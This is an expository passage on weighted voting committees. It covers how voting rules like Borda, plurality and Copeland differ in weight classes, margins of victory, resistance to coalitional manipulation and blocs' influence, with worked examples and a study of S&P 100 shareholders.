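The number of Borda classes grows with the number of options, even if only two blocs have votes. Suppose bloc 1 has j votes and bloc 2 has one. Bloc 1 ranks *b* first and *a* second, while bloc 2 ranks *a* first and *b* in place k. Bloc 1 gives *b* a lead of j points and bloc 2 reduces it by k − 1, so *b* wins if j is at least k, and *a* wins otherwise. Because k can be any place from second place to last place, every ratio from 1:1 to (m − 1):1 belongs to a different class. With ten options there are nine such ratios, and a bloc that outweighs the other by more than 9 to 1 is a dictator. *Weighted Scoring Committees* extends this proof to every scoring rule that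 gives a different number of points for each place.

Under antiplurality, the weights matter less when there are more options. If there are more options than blocs, at least one option has no last places, and the alphabetically first such option wins. A bloc's size then makes no difference as long as it has some votes, so there are only as many classes as blocs. With three blocs and three options, weights can matter only if each bloc ranks a different option last, in which case the option that the smallest bloc ranks last wins. Weights of (60,39,1) and (34,34,32) are therefore equivalent, and the five classes differ only in which blocs tie for smallest and which have no votes.

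### An M-shaped pattern

It would be natural to expect rules between plurality and Borda to have between 6 and 51 classes. They have about three times as many as Borda. *Weighted Scoring Committees* reports these counts for three blocs and three options:

| Points for second place (s) | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 6 |
| 0.1 | 163 |
| 0.2 | 163 |
| 0.3 | 155 |
| 0.4 | 147 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 51 |
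| 0.6 | 217 |
| 0.7 | 221 |
| 0.8 | 217 |
| 0.9 | 229 |
| 1 (antiplurality) | 5 |

These numbers form an M on a graph, with abrupt changes at s = 0, ½ and 1. The count is already 163 at s = 0.01, rises from 146 at 0.49 to 216 at 0.51, and is still 229 at 0.99.

The paper leaves the cause of the pattern to future research, but the coefficients explain much of it. A bloc's coefficient in the comparison between two options is 1 if it ranks them first and last, 1 − s if it ranks them first and second, and s if it ranks them second and third. Under Borda, 1 − s and s are equal, so the coefficients have only two sizes. Under plurality and antiplurality, one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Any other value of s gives three different sizes, which allow up to 75 lines in the triangle, compared with 21 for Borda and 6 for plurality or antiplurality.

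The right side of the M is higher, even though the same lines are available at s and 1 − s, because a tie affects the winner only if the third option has fewer points than the tied pair. Reversing all the rankings turns a tie for first place under s into a tie for last place under 1 − s, so a line that affects the winner under one rule may not affect it under the other. For example, the lines on which one bloc has exactly half the votes affect the winner under plurality but not under antiplurality. If bloc 1 ranks *a* last and blocs 2 and 3 rank *b* last, *c* wins under antiplurality whether or not bloc 1 outweighs the others, because no bloc ranks it last.

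A rule can have many classes even if changes in weight rarely affect decisions. As s approaches ½, the 75 lines move towards the 21 Borda lines, and most of the extra classes are thin strips between lines that almost coincide. A committee that awards 100, 49 and 0 points has nearly three times as many classes as one that awards 100, 50 and 0, but the two elect the same option unless the scores are very close.

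### Whether small changes in weight should matter

Kurz and colleagues argue that a rule more sensitive to weights can give parties more incentive to campaign and investors more incentive to buy voting stock. Under plurality, holder 1's next threshold is 7 million shares if the other holdings stay the same, and crossing it changes the winner in 48 of the 216 profiles. Under Borda, if holder 1 buys just one share from holder 2, the winner changes in 6 profiles. Under plurality, holder 1 therefore gains a lot from crossing the threshold and nothing from smaller purchases, whereas Borda spreads the gains over many smaller steps. The same applies to a party trying to persuade a member of parliament to switch sides.

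Having more classes also helps when choosing the weights. Kurz and colleagues give the example of a federation of three states that wants each state's influence to follow a chosen function of its population. The federation has a better chance of finding suitable weights under Borda, which has 51 classes, than under antiplurality, which has five.

Smaller blocs benefit from the higher dictator threshold. With three options and one bloc holding 60% of the votes, the other blocs can never change the result under plurality, but they sometimes can under Borda. Kondratev and Nesterov suggest that this gives minorities more reason to vote, and that a rule under which they cannot affect the result may discourage them from voting and so make the majority even larger. Not every small bloc benefits, since the bloc with one vote in the (9,6,1) committee is powerless under Borda too.

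Because lower rankings affect the result, the Borda count also rewards insincere voting. Suppose a bloc of 6 ranks *a*>*b*>*c* and a bloc of 4 ranks *b*>*a*>*c*. Candidate *a* wins by 16 points to 14. If the bloc of 4 instead votes *b*>*c*>*a*, *b* wins by 14 to 12, although 60% of the votes put *a* first. Under plurality or pairwise majority, the bloc of 6 would be a dictator, so the bloc of 4 could not change the winner.

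The main argument for rules with few classes is stability. A committee whose membership changes often may not want each arrival or departure to affect how it decides. But members may disagree about whether this stability is an advantage. *Weighted Scoring Committees* discusses reviews of voting weights at the International Monetary Fund. If a review leaves the weights in the same class, a country whose share has fallen can be pleased that it has kept its influence, while a country whose share has risen can complain that it has gained none.

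Sensitivity also makes forecasts less reliable. Pollsters know the sizes of voter groups only approximately, and Kurz and colleagues point out that pollsters can accept a larger error when an estimate is in the middle of a class than when it is near the edge. The classes under Borda are small, so an estimate is more likely to be near an edge. Kurz and colleagues find a similar problem in measuring influence. For most rules, knowing roughly which bloc is large, medium or small is enough, but Borda usually requires the exact weights.

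This is less of a problem if the pollster already knows how each group ranks the options. A single profile with three options has only three comparisons under Borda, as under plurality, so at most three lines matter and the estimate may be far from all of them. Finding out the rankings is harder. A plurality forecast requires only each group's favourite, but a Borda forecast also requires its second choice, and a mistake about a large group's second choice can change the predicted winner even if the estimated weights are right.

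## How much weight must move to change the winner

A committee that knows every bloc's ranking can calculate how much weight would have to move before another option wins. Suppose X leads Y by D points under a scoring rule, and each vote adds gi points to that lead in bloc i and gj points in bloc j. Moving one vote from bloc i to bloc j reduces the lead by gi − gj, so Y catches up once

D / (gi − gj)

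votes have moved. This works only if gi is greater than gj. Otherwise the transfer leaves the lead unchanged or increases it.

In the hiring committee with blocs of 6, 5 and 3 members, *d* leads *c* by one Borda point. Each member of bloc 1 adds 2 points to this lead, while each member of bloc 2 subtracts 1 and each member of bloc 3 subtracts 2. Moving one member from bloc 1 to bloc 3 therefore cuts the lead by 4 points, so moving a quarter of a member's weight produces a tie. A tie would also result from moving a third of a member's weight from bloc 1 to bloc 2, or a whole member's from bloc 2 to bloc 3. Moving weight towards bloc 1 helps *d* against *c* but also helps *a*, so the formula has to cover every rival. Even if all three members of bloc 3 joined bloc 1, *d* would still beat *a* by 37 points to 36.

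Pairwise contests and the plurality rule work the same way. Under plurality, *a* leads *b* by one vote, so moving half a member from bloc 1 to bloc 2 ties them. The Condorcet winner *c* leads *a*, *d* and *e* by two votes each. Each member who moves to bloc 1 reduces these leads by two, so *c* ties with all three after one whole member moves. The Copeland rule then elects *d*, which beats *b* and *e* and ties with the other two. It also takes one whole member to produce a tie in the runoff, either by joining bloc 1, which ties the final between *a* and *b*, or by moving from bloc 2 to bloc 3, which ties *b* with *c* for second place.

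As shares of the vote, these thresholds are 1.8% for Borda, 3.6% for plurality and 7.1% for the other two rules. This order depends on the committee's weights. If bloc 1 had eight members, 1.25 members would have to move under Borda and 1.5 under plurality, while *c* would already be tied with *a*, *d* and *e*.

### The margin of victory of an election

The calculation so far moves votes only between existing blocs, but voters in an election can change to any ranking. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of voters who can change the winner, or the set of tied winners, by voting differently. Under plurality, it is half the gap between the top two options, rounded up. Under Borda, a member of bloc 1 who moves *c* to the top and *d* to the bottom reduces *d*'s lead by 6 points, compared with 4 for adopting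 bloc 3's ranking.

In the committee of 14, moving one voter is enough to change the winner under all four rules. In a committee ten times as large, with blocs of 60, 50 and 30, the number needed differs between rules.

| Rule | Winner and lead | Votes to move between existing blocs | Ballots to change if any ranking is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | *d*, by 10 points | 2.5 | 2 |
| Plurality | *a*, by 10 votes | 5 | 5 |
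| Plurality with a runoff | *b*, by 20 votes in the final | 10 | 10 |
| Copeland | *c*, by 20 votes over *a*, *d* and *e* | 10 | 10 |

Election officials need the margin of victory for audits, in which they compare a random sample of paper records with the electronic count. The larger the margin, the fewer records they have to check. When Xia wrote, most audit methods assumed plurality voting, and extending them to other rules requires a way to compute the margin.

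The margin is easy to compute for scoring rules. For each rival, Xia's algorithm sorts the ballots by how strongly they favour the winner over that rival, strongest first. It then changes them one at a time in that order, putting the rival first and the winner last, until the winner no longer wins. The margin is the smallest number of changes needed across all rivals. Under plurality with a runoff, the algorithm checks whether a given number of changed ballots could keep the winner out of the final and, if not, whether they could bring in a finalist who would beat the winner.

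Other rules are harder. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Xia's results are these:

| Rule | Computing the margin of victory |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules, approval voting, plurality with a runoff | Quick |
| Minimax, Copeland | NP-complete in general, but quick if the margin is below a fixed number |
| Instant runoff, ranked pairs | NP-complete even to decide whether one voter can change the winner |

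The hardness results put no limit on the number of options, so they matter less for a committee with a shortlist of five.

The margin can sometimes be estimated well when it can't be computed exactly. Under minimax, the estimate uses the gap between the winner's lead in its worst contest and the closest rival's lead in its worst contest, counting a defeat as a negative lead. Changing one ballot shifts each lead by at most 2 votes, so it closes the gap by at most 4. Xia shows that changing half as many ballots as there are votes in the gap is always enough. The margin is therefore between a quarter and half of the gap. In the committee of 140, *c* wins its closest contest by 20 votes and *d* loses its worst by 20, so the gap is 40 and the margin is between 10 and 20 (the exact figure is 10). For Copeland, Xia's method may overestimate the margin by a factor that grows with the logarithm of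 the number of options. For instant runoff and ranked pairs, no quick method can guarantee an estimate within even a factor of two unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly.

Later work has mostly looked for practical ways around these limits. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, by Blom, Teague and colleagues, presents a faster exact search for instant-runoff margins. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) estimates the margin from a sample of ballots, with an error that depends on the margin and the size of the electorate. It gives efficient sampling methods for minimax and Copeland, although computing the exact margin is NP-hard for both, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

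### Margins for each option in pairwise contests

A single number for the whole election does not show how close each losing option came, or which of several tied winners is safest. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong therefore gave every option its own margin in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019). A winner's margin is the smallest number of pairwise results that would have to be reversed to make it lose. A loser's margin is minus the smallest number that would have to be reversed to make it win. They wanted to tell options apart because many methods based on pairwise results select large sets of winners.

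Döring and Peters extend this to contests with vote counts, where the margin is the number of individual votes to reverse across all the contests. They apply it to Borda, Split Cycle and the weighted uncovered set, which contains the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and does at least as well against every other option.

In one example, each pairwise contest among four options has ten votes. Option *a* beats *b* by 9 to 1 and *c* by 8 to 2 but loses to *d* by 4 to 6. Option *b* beats *c* by 8 to 2, *c* beats *d* by 7 to 3, and *d* beats *b* by 7 to 3. The winning margins, in the same order, are 8, 6, 2, 6, 4 and 4 votes.

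| Option | Borda score | Borda margin | Split Cycle margin | Weighted uncovered set margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 21 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| *b* | 12 | −5 | −3 | −1 |
| *c* | 11 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| *d* | 16 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Under Borda, reversing two of the votes for *a* against *d* leaves *a* ahead by 19 points to 18, while reversing three puts *d* ahead by 19 to 18.

Split Cycle elects both *a* and *d*. It cancels *d*'s win over *a* because the lead of 2 is the smallest in every cycle that contains it. If two voters switched from *a* to *d* in that contest, the lead would be 6, the smallest lead in each of those cycles would be *c*'s lead of 4 over *d*, and *a* would lose. Option *d* is less secure, because it would lose if a single voter switched from *d* to *c*. Then *c*'s lead over *d* would rise to 6, *d*'s lead of 4 over *b* would become the smallest in the cycle of *b*, *c* and *d*,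 and *c*'s win over *d* would stand. The margins can therefore break the tie, here in favour of *a*.

A winner's margin is quick to compute for Borda, Split Cycle and the weighted uncovered set. A loser's margin is also quick to compute for Borda, but computing it is NP-complete for the other two. Under Split Cycle, for example, unseating *a* only requires making one defeat of *a* count, but making *c* a winner requires both of its defeats, by *a* and by *b*, to become weakest links in cycles. The smallest change that does this reverses one vote in each of three contests, including the one between *d* and *a*, which does not involve *c*.

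These margins count each comparison separately, but one changed ballot can alter several at once. The reversed votes can also be inconsistent, since a voter could end up preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The measure works better for a sports league, where each match is separate, than for a committee whose members submit rankings.

### How large a coalition must be in a large electorate

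When many people vote independently, the typical margin depends on whether the leading options are equally popular. If a million voters choose between two options by tossing a coin, the lead has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters, and the margin of victory is half the lead. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing the first option, its expected lead is 20,000 votes. The standard deviation is still about 1,000, so the first option is almost certain to win.

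Xia proved that, for all the rules in the table above, the margin is almost certain to grow either in proportion to the number of voters or in proportion to its square root as the electorate grows. The proof assumes that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which every ranking has some chance.

The same threshold applies to a coalition of voters who coordinate their ballots to change the winner. In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) consider a coalition of n voters facing N others under a scoring rule. The coalition can change the lead between two options by at most n times the points for first place. The lead among the N others varies on the order of √N, so the chance that it is small enough to overturn is at most on the order of n/√N. If n grows more slowly than √N, this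 chance approaches zero as N grows.

If the coalition's size n grows faster than √N but more slowly than the number of voters N, the coalition can almost always choose the winner among options tied for the highest expected score. If one option alone has the highest expected score, the coalition can almost never stop it from winning.

*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extends the square-root threshold to a class that includes nearly every common voting rule. Under the rules in this class, each ballot contributes a list of scores, and the result depends only on the order of the totals.

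A coalition's power to change the result grows gradually near the threshold. In the coin-tossing electorate, 100 additional voters acting together can decide the result only if the lead is below 100, which happens in 8% of elections. A coalition of 1,000 can decide 68%, and one of 3,000 can decide 99.7%. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved more generally that in an electorate of n, the chance that a coalition of c√n voters can change the result rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. This holds whether the coalition is a fixed group or the voters best placed to change the result, so it also covers the margin of victory. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, had found the same smooth curve in simulations of antiplurality voting.

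Xia (2022) finds in *The Impact of a Coalition* that the chance that a coalition of B members among n voters can change the winner is of the order of B/√n until it levels off, so each extra member adds about the same amount. Making the last-placed option win is much harder because it has to overtake all the others. With m options, the chance under scoring rules other than antiplurality is of the order of (B/√n)^(m − 1). If B is a tenth of √n, this is roughly one in a thousand with four options, compared with one in ten for changing the winner at all.

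These results depend on voters choosing independently, which members of a bloc do not. If the million voters form 100 equal blocs and each bloc tosses one coin, the standard deviation of the lead is 100,000 votes instead of 1,000. A coalition of 1,000 could then decide the result only if the blocs split exactly 50 to 50, which happens in 8% of elections, compared with 68% with independent voters. The square root of the number of voters is a useful guide to the size of coalition that can change the winner in a mass electorate without organised groups, but in a parliament or a shareholders' meeting, the sizes of the blocs matter much more.

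### Blocs that cannot divide their votes

A coalition of single voters can spread its votes among rankings in any proportion, but a bloc has to cast all its votes for one ranking. This can make the best strategy for a coalition of blocs difficult to find.

Suppose a coalition wants *a* to win under antiplurality. The other voters have cast 15 last-place votes against *a* and none against *b* or *c*. The coalition has 30 votes and ties are broken alphabetically, so *a* wins only if the coalition puts *b* last with exactly 15 votes and *c* last with the other 15. Thirty single voters can do this. Blocs of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can too, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4. Blocs of 8, 8, 8, 3 and 3 also total 30 but cannot be split into two groups of 15.

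The partition problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and it is NP-complete. Any such list, whether or not it can be split this way, can serve as the weights in an election like this one, so finding the coalition's strategy is at least as hard.

Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, study how the difficulty of manipulating an election depends on the rule and the number of options. With equal weights, only the number of votes for each ranking matters. Ten voters can divide their votes among the six rankings of three options in 3,003 ways, and this number grows moderately with the size of the coalition. Ten blocs with different weights have 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, and each extra bloc multiplies the number by six. Working out how a weighted coalition can elect its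 chosen option becomes NP-hard at three options under Borda and antiplurality, and at four under Copeland and minimax. Under some other rules it becomes NP-hard only at seven options, or never. It is always easy under plurality, because every bloc votes for the option the coalition wants.

Some researchers had hoped that this difficulty would protect elections from strategic voting. It does little to protect a small committee, because five blocs that can each put *b* or *c* last have only 32 combinations to check. Procaccia and Rosenschein argue that in large electorates, the coalition's total weight usually determines whether it can succeed, and how that weight divides into blocs rarely matters. The coalition in the example needs an exact split only because it has no votes to spare. With 40 votes in blocs of 8, it could succeed by putting *b* last with 16 and *c* last with 24.

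### Which rules resist coalitions best

The margin of victory is calculated as if any voter might change their ballot, including those who like the current winner. But a coalition has a motive to change its ballots only if all its members prefer the new winner.

- Under Borda, one member of bloc 3 can elect *c* instead of *d* by moving *d* to the bottom of the ballot, which makes the score 33 to 32.
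- Under plurality, two members of bloc 3 can elect *b* instead of *a* by voting for *b*, who then has 7 votes to 6.
- Under a runoff, two members of bloc 1 can put *c* first. This leaves *a* with 4 votes against 5 each for *b* and *c*, and *c* wins the final. They had ranked *c* fourth and *b* last.
- Under Copeland, no coalition can succeed. Bloc 1 can at best produce a tie between *c* and *d*, which *c* wins on the alphabet.

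Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, models a large electorate in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. This amounts to one bloc with a share θ of the votes and the rest spread evenly over all rankings. For every rule studied, Durand finds a threshold for θ below which some coalition can almost always profit by misreporting its preferences, and above which this is almost never possible.

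Let *A* be the option that the bloc ranks first, and let *B* be a rival. With m options, *A* has a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first places. Half of the other voters, a share of (1 − θ)/2, prefer *B* to *A*, and they can all vote for *B*. Under plurality, this coalition wins if (1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to the threshold θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

Under minimax, the same voters already support *B* against *A*, so they cannot improve *B*'s result in that contest. They can, however, rank a third option *C* above *A* to give *A* a heavy defeat. *A* then keeps only the votes of those who prefer it to both *B* and *C*, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. The plan can work if this share is less than (1 − θ)/2, which means θ < 1/7. If θ > 1/4, *A*'s remaining share is above one half, so the coalition cannot stop *A* from being the Condorcet winner, and *A* wins under every rule that always elects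 the Condorcet winner.

Instant runoff has a threshold of zero. When k options remain, *A* has θ + (1 − θ)/k of the first places, which is more than the average of 1/k. The voters who rank *A* first among these options prefer it to *B*, so none of them joins the coalition, and *A* is never in last place.

| Rule | Threshold with 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
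| Plurality with a runoff | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black's rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Antiplurality | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copeland has the same threshold as Black's rule from five options upwards. With fewer, the threshold depends on how it breaks ties.

Durand tested these predictions on 11,215 preference profiles based on Netflix ratings and 10,044 based on 162 elections with ranked ballots collected by FairVote. For each profile and rule, a program searched for a coalition that could benefit from manipulation. With five options, the rules' order of vulnerability largely matched the prediction in both datasets, although the elections were much less open to manipulation overall. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze differed by less than half a percentage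 point. Instant runoff was vulnerable in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles for every number of options. Antiplurality was less vulnerable than predicted when there were few options.

The election data provide less evidence than the number of profiles suggests, because Durand produced them by randomly altering the 162 originals and filling in incomplete ballots at random. Because the two collections are so different, their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

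The test also ignores coalition size, so a profile counts as vulnerable even if manipulating it would require half the electorate to coordinate. Comparisons based on size can favour other rules. Pritchard and Slinko's *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* proves that in large electorates with three or four options, Borda has the highest average threshold coalition size of all scoring rules. Durand's model ranks it below plurality. Borda can therefore look better to a committee worried about a few strategic voters than to one facing a large organised opposition.

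Instant runoff does best in Durand's comparison, but it can make a winner lose by gaining votes. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze do not have this failure, and with five or more options they have the lowest threshold of the rules in the table that avoid it.

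## How much influence a given weight brings, with the IMF board as an example

The margin of victory shows how close a decision was for one set of rankings. To measure a bloc's influence over many future decisions, one can calculate the share of all possible profiles in which the bloc could have changed the winner.

### The Penrose–Banzhaf index for two options

Lionel Penrose proposed this method for votes on two options in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. For any one of n blocs, the other n − 1 can divide between the two options in 2^(n−1) ways. That bloc's Penrose–Banzhaf index is the fraction of these ways in which its own vote decides the result.

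In the hiring committee with blocs of 6, 5 and 3 members, each bloc decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. This happens in two of the four ways the other two can vote, so each bloc has an index of ½. The indices add up to 1.5 because two blocs can be decisive at the same time.

A small shift in weight can change the index considerably in the earlier committee with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If one percentage point moves from the second bloc to the first, the indices are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. If one point moves the other way, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the smallest bloc has no influence although it still holds 10% of the votes. Luxembourg likewise had votes in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972, but they could never change the outcome of a qualified-majority decision.

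### The index for three or more options

With two options, a bloc can only switch its vote from one to the other, but with three it can replace its ranking with any of five others, some of which may change the winner. Kurz and colleagues therefore measure a bloc's influence as the chance that a random change in its ranking changes the winner, starting from a random profile. The reason for the change does not matter, whether the bloc changed its mind, made a deal with another bloc or sold its vote.

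If a dictator switches at random to another ranking of three options, the winner changes in only four cases out of five, because one of the five other rankings keeps the same favourite. The index therefore divides each bloc's chance of changing the winner by the dictator's, which is (m! − (m−1)!)/(m! − 1) with m options. A dictator scores 1, a powerless bloc scores 0, and a bloc with 0.5 affects the outcome half as often as it would if it held all the votes. For two options, the index is the same as Penrose and Banzhaf's.

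For example, suppose the hiring committee uses the Borda rule, and blocs 1, 2 and 3 rank the candidates *b*>*c*>*a*, *a*>*b*>*c* and *c*>*b*>*a*, respectively. Candidate *b* wins with 20 points to 12 for *c* and 10 for *a*. The table lists the scores of *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, after one bloc changes its ranking and the other two keep theirs.

| New ranking | Bloc 1 adopts it | Bloc 2 adopts it | Bloc 3 adopts it |
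|---|---|---|---|
| *a*>*b*>*c* | 22, 14, 6: *a* wins | its present ranking | 16, 20, 6: *b* wins |
| *a*>*c*>*b* | 22, 8, 12: *a* wins | 10, 15, 17: *c* wins | 16, 17, 9: *b* wins |
| *b*>*a*>*c* | 16, 20, 6: *b* wins | 5, 25, 12: *b* wins | 13, 23, 6: *b* wins |
| *b*>*c*>*a* | its present ranking | 0, 25, 17: *b* wins | 10, 23, 9: *b* wins |
| *c*>*a*>*b* | 16, 8, 18: *c* wins | 5, 15, 22: *c* wins | 13, 17, 12: *b* wins |
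| *c*>*b*>*a* | 10, 14, 18: *c* wins | 0, 20, 22: *c* wins | its present ranking |

Bloc 1 can change the winner with four of its five alternative ballots, and bloc 2 can with three. Bloc 3 cannot change the winner, because without its votes *b* has 17 points and *a* has 10, and bloc 3 can add at most 6 to *a*'s score.

There are 216 profiles with three blocs, and a dictator would change the winner 4 times in each, or 864 times in all. Across these profiles, bloc 1 changes the Borda winner 588 times, bloc 2 changes it 516 times and bloc 3 changes it 312 times. Dividing by 864 gives influences of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.36.

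| Rule | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.56, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.74, 0.62, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.38 |
| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |

Copeland gives the three blocs equal influence because any two of them outvote the third. A runoff gives the two larger blocs equal influence because their favourites go to the final whenever the three blocs disagree. Only Borda gives each bloc a different amount of influence.

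Other definitions would also match the Penrose–Banzhaf index for two options. One could check only whether any ranking by a bloc changes the winner, and blocs 1 and 2 would then score equally in the profile above. Or one could count the other candidates a bloc can elect, which are *a* and *c* for bloc 1 but only *c* for bloc 2. Kurz and colleagues chose their version because it measures how sensitive the decision is to each bloc's wishes, but they do not argue that it is the only sensible one.

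### Why the largest bloc gains under plurality

Under plurality, bloc 1 chooses the winner, as a dictator would, unless blocs 2 and 3 share a favourite. With m options, this happens with probability 1/m, so bloc 1's influence is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.67 for three options and 0.90 for ten.

Bloc 2 can affect the result only if blocs 1 and 3 disagree. It can then elect bloc 3's favourite by voting for it, and any other vote lets bloc 1's favourite win. A change in bloc 2's first choice therefore matters only if it moves to or from bloc 3's favourite. With m options, this is true of a fraction 2/m of changes. Multiplying by the probability that blocs 1 and 3 disagree gives 2(m − 1)/m² as the probability that a change in bloc 2's first choice changes the winner. This is 0.44 for three options and 0.18 for ten. The same formula holds for bloc 3.

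Under a runoff, bloc 3's influence is exactly ½ for any number of options. When the other two blocs have different favourites, bloc 3's preference between those favourites decides the winner, either by giving one a majority in the first round or by settling the final between them. A random change reverses that preference half the time.

### Which rule gives which bloc the most influence

Kurz and colleagues compare the rules for all divisions of the votes among three blocs. For decisions on three options, the results are roughly these:

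- A bloc with between half and two thirds of the votes should prefer any of the other rules to Borda, and the remaining blocs should prefer Borda, the only rule that does not make it a dictator.
- The largest bloc in a committee without a majority has more influence under plurality than under Copeland or a runoff. Borda usually gives it slightly more still, as it does in the hiring committee.
- A second-largest bloc with at least a third of the votes does better under Borda than under plurality.
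- The smallest bloc does worst under Borda if the other two each have between a third and a half. In the hiring committee, Copeland is best for it.

The number of options can change this advice. With four or five candidates, bloc 1 of the hiring committee has more influence under plurality than under Borda. The two larger blocs also have more influence under Copeland than under the runoff, although the differences are small.

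Rules that break majority cycles by the size of the defeats fall between plurality and Copeland. In an earlier version of their study, Kurz and colleagues calculate influences of 0.60, 0.53 and 0.53 for the Schulze rule with three options. Bloc 1 has more influence than under Copeland because Schulze elects the largest bloc's favourite in a cycle.

A committee designer may care more about whether influence matches the votes than about any one bloc. Under Borda, the three blocs have 42%, 36% and 22% of the total influence, and they hold 43%, 36% and 21% of the votes. The gaps add up to 2.7 percentage points for Borda, compared with 14.3 for plurality, 19.2 for the runoff and 23.8 for Copeland. Borda has the smallest total gap for most divisions of the votes, which fits its large number of weight classes.

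### Influence and success

A bloc with a lot of influence may still not get the outcome it wants. For example, its vote may decide which of three candidates wins when it prefers a fourth. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2025), in *Successful Voting in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, therefore measure how well decisions match a voter's ranking. Their top choice index is the probability that the voter's favourite wins. Their average rank index gives 1 point if the favourite wins, 0 if the last choice wins and evenly spaced points in between, and averages these over all profiles. With three options and independent rankings, a voter with no votes scores ⅓ on the top choice index and ½ on the average rank index by luck.

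The table gives the results for three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes who choose among three options.

| Rule | Top choice index | Average rank index |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.78, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Plurality with a runoff | 0.67, 0.67, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.72 |
| Copeland | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.75, 0.66 |

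The largest shareholder does best under plurality and the smallest does best under Copeland, whether measured by the chance of electing their favourite or by average rank. The middle shareholder has the best chance of electing its favourite under a runoff, but on average rank it does equally well under every rule except plurality.

Suppose the smallest shareholder sells half its stake to the middle one, so that the shares become 45%, 45% and 10%. The buyer's average rank index rises from 0.67 to 0.75 under plurality and from 0.75 to 0.79 under Borda, but stays the same under the other two rules. Under plurality, the largest shareholder's index falls from 0.83 to 0.75, although its stake is unchanged, because it now ties with the buyer when all three favourites differ. If the stake sold were 9% instead of 10%, the sale would affect decisions only under Borda.

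Hörner and colleagues also prove a general result for voters with equal weights. If the voters are interchangeable before anyone knows their rankings, plurality gives each of them the best chance of getting their favourite, and Borda gives each the best average rank. Interchangeable voters all have the same expected success, so a rule that maximises the group's total also maximises each member's expected success. Plurality elects the option that the most voters put first, and Borda elects the one with the highest average position.

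The group total still works this way when weights are unequal, as long as each voter's success counts in proportion to its votes. The advice for an individual voter no longer holds, because with three blocs even a slight departure from equal weights can make another rule better for one of them. If bloc 1 faces two equal blocs and wants its favourite to win, and the blocs' rankings tend to be similar, its best rule is Copeland when it has less than a third of the votes and plurality when it has between a third and three sevenths. Between three sevenths and a half, plurality and Borda are equally good for it.

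These calculations assume sincere voting. Allowing for strategic voting is difficult because there is often no single prediction of how people would vote. With shares of 45%, 35% and 20% and one ordinary set of rankings, Hörner, Mayer and Napel count 40 equilibria under plurality, meaning combinations of votes in which no shareholder could do better by changing only their own vote. However, a voter who knows nothing about the others' rankings has little reason to vote insincerely. The researchers checked more than a million divisions of the votes among three blocs, and in about 99% or more of them, voting sincerely gave every such voter the best expected average rank.

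### Shareholder meetings

Large companies have many more than three shareholders, so Hörner and colleagues also looked at the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. They used ownership data from January 2022 for the 92 companies whose shares all have the same voting rights. In each company they treated the ten largest shareholders as blocs and the rest as a mass of tiny voters. On average the largest shareholder held 10.8% of the shares, the tenth-largest 1.1%, and the mass 62%.

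If all rankings are equally likely and independent, the tiny voters divide evenly among the six rankings and cancel each other out. The ten large blocs then decide the winner, and their rankings can combine in about 60 million ways. In three of the companies (Oracle, T-Mobile US and Walmart), the largest shareholder is in effect a dictator under all four rules, although it holds less than half of the shares.

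In the other 89 companies, the best rules are mostly those that the theorem recommends for equal weights. Plurality gives the largest shareholder the best chance of electing its favourite in all 89 companies, and the second-largest in 50. Borda gives the largest shareholder the best average rank in 76 companies, and the tenth-largest in 70. The main exceptions are third-largest shareholders, who get the best average rank from Copeland in 33 companies, and second-largest shareholders, whose favourites win most often under a runoff in 29. When rankings tend to resemble each other, Borda gives the best average rank to all but 5 of the 920 shareholders.

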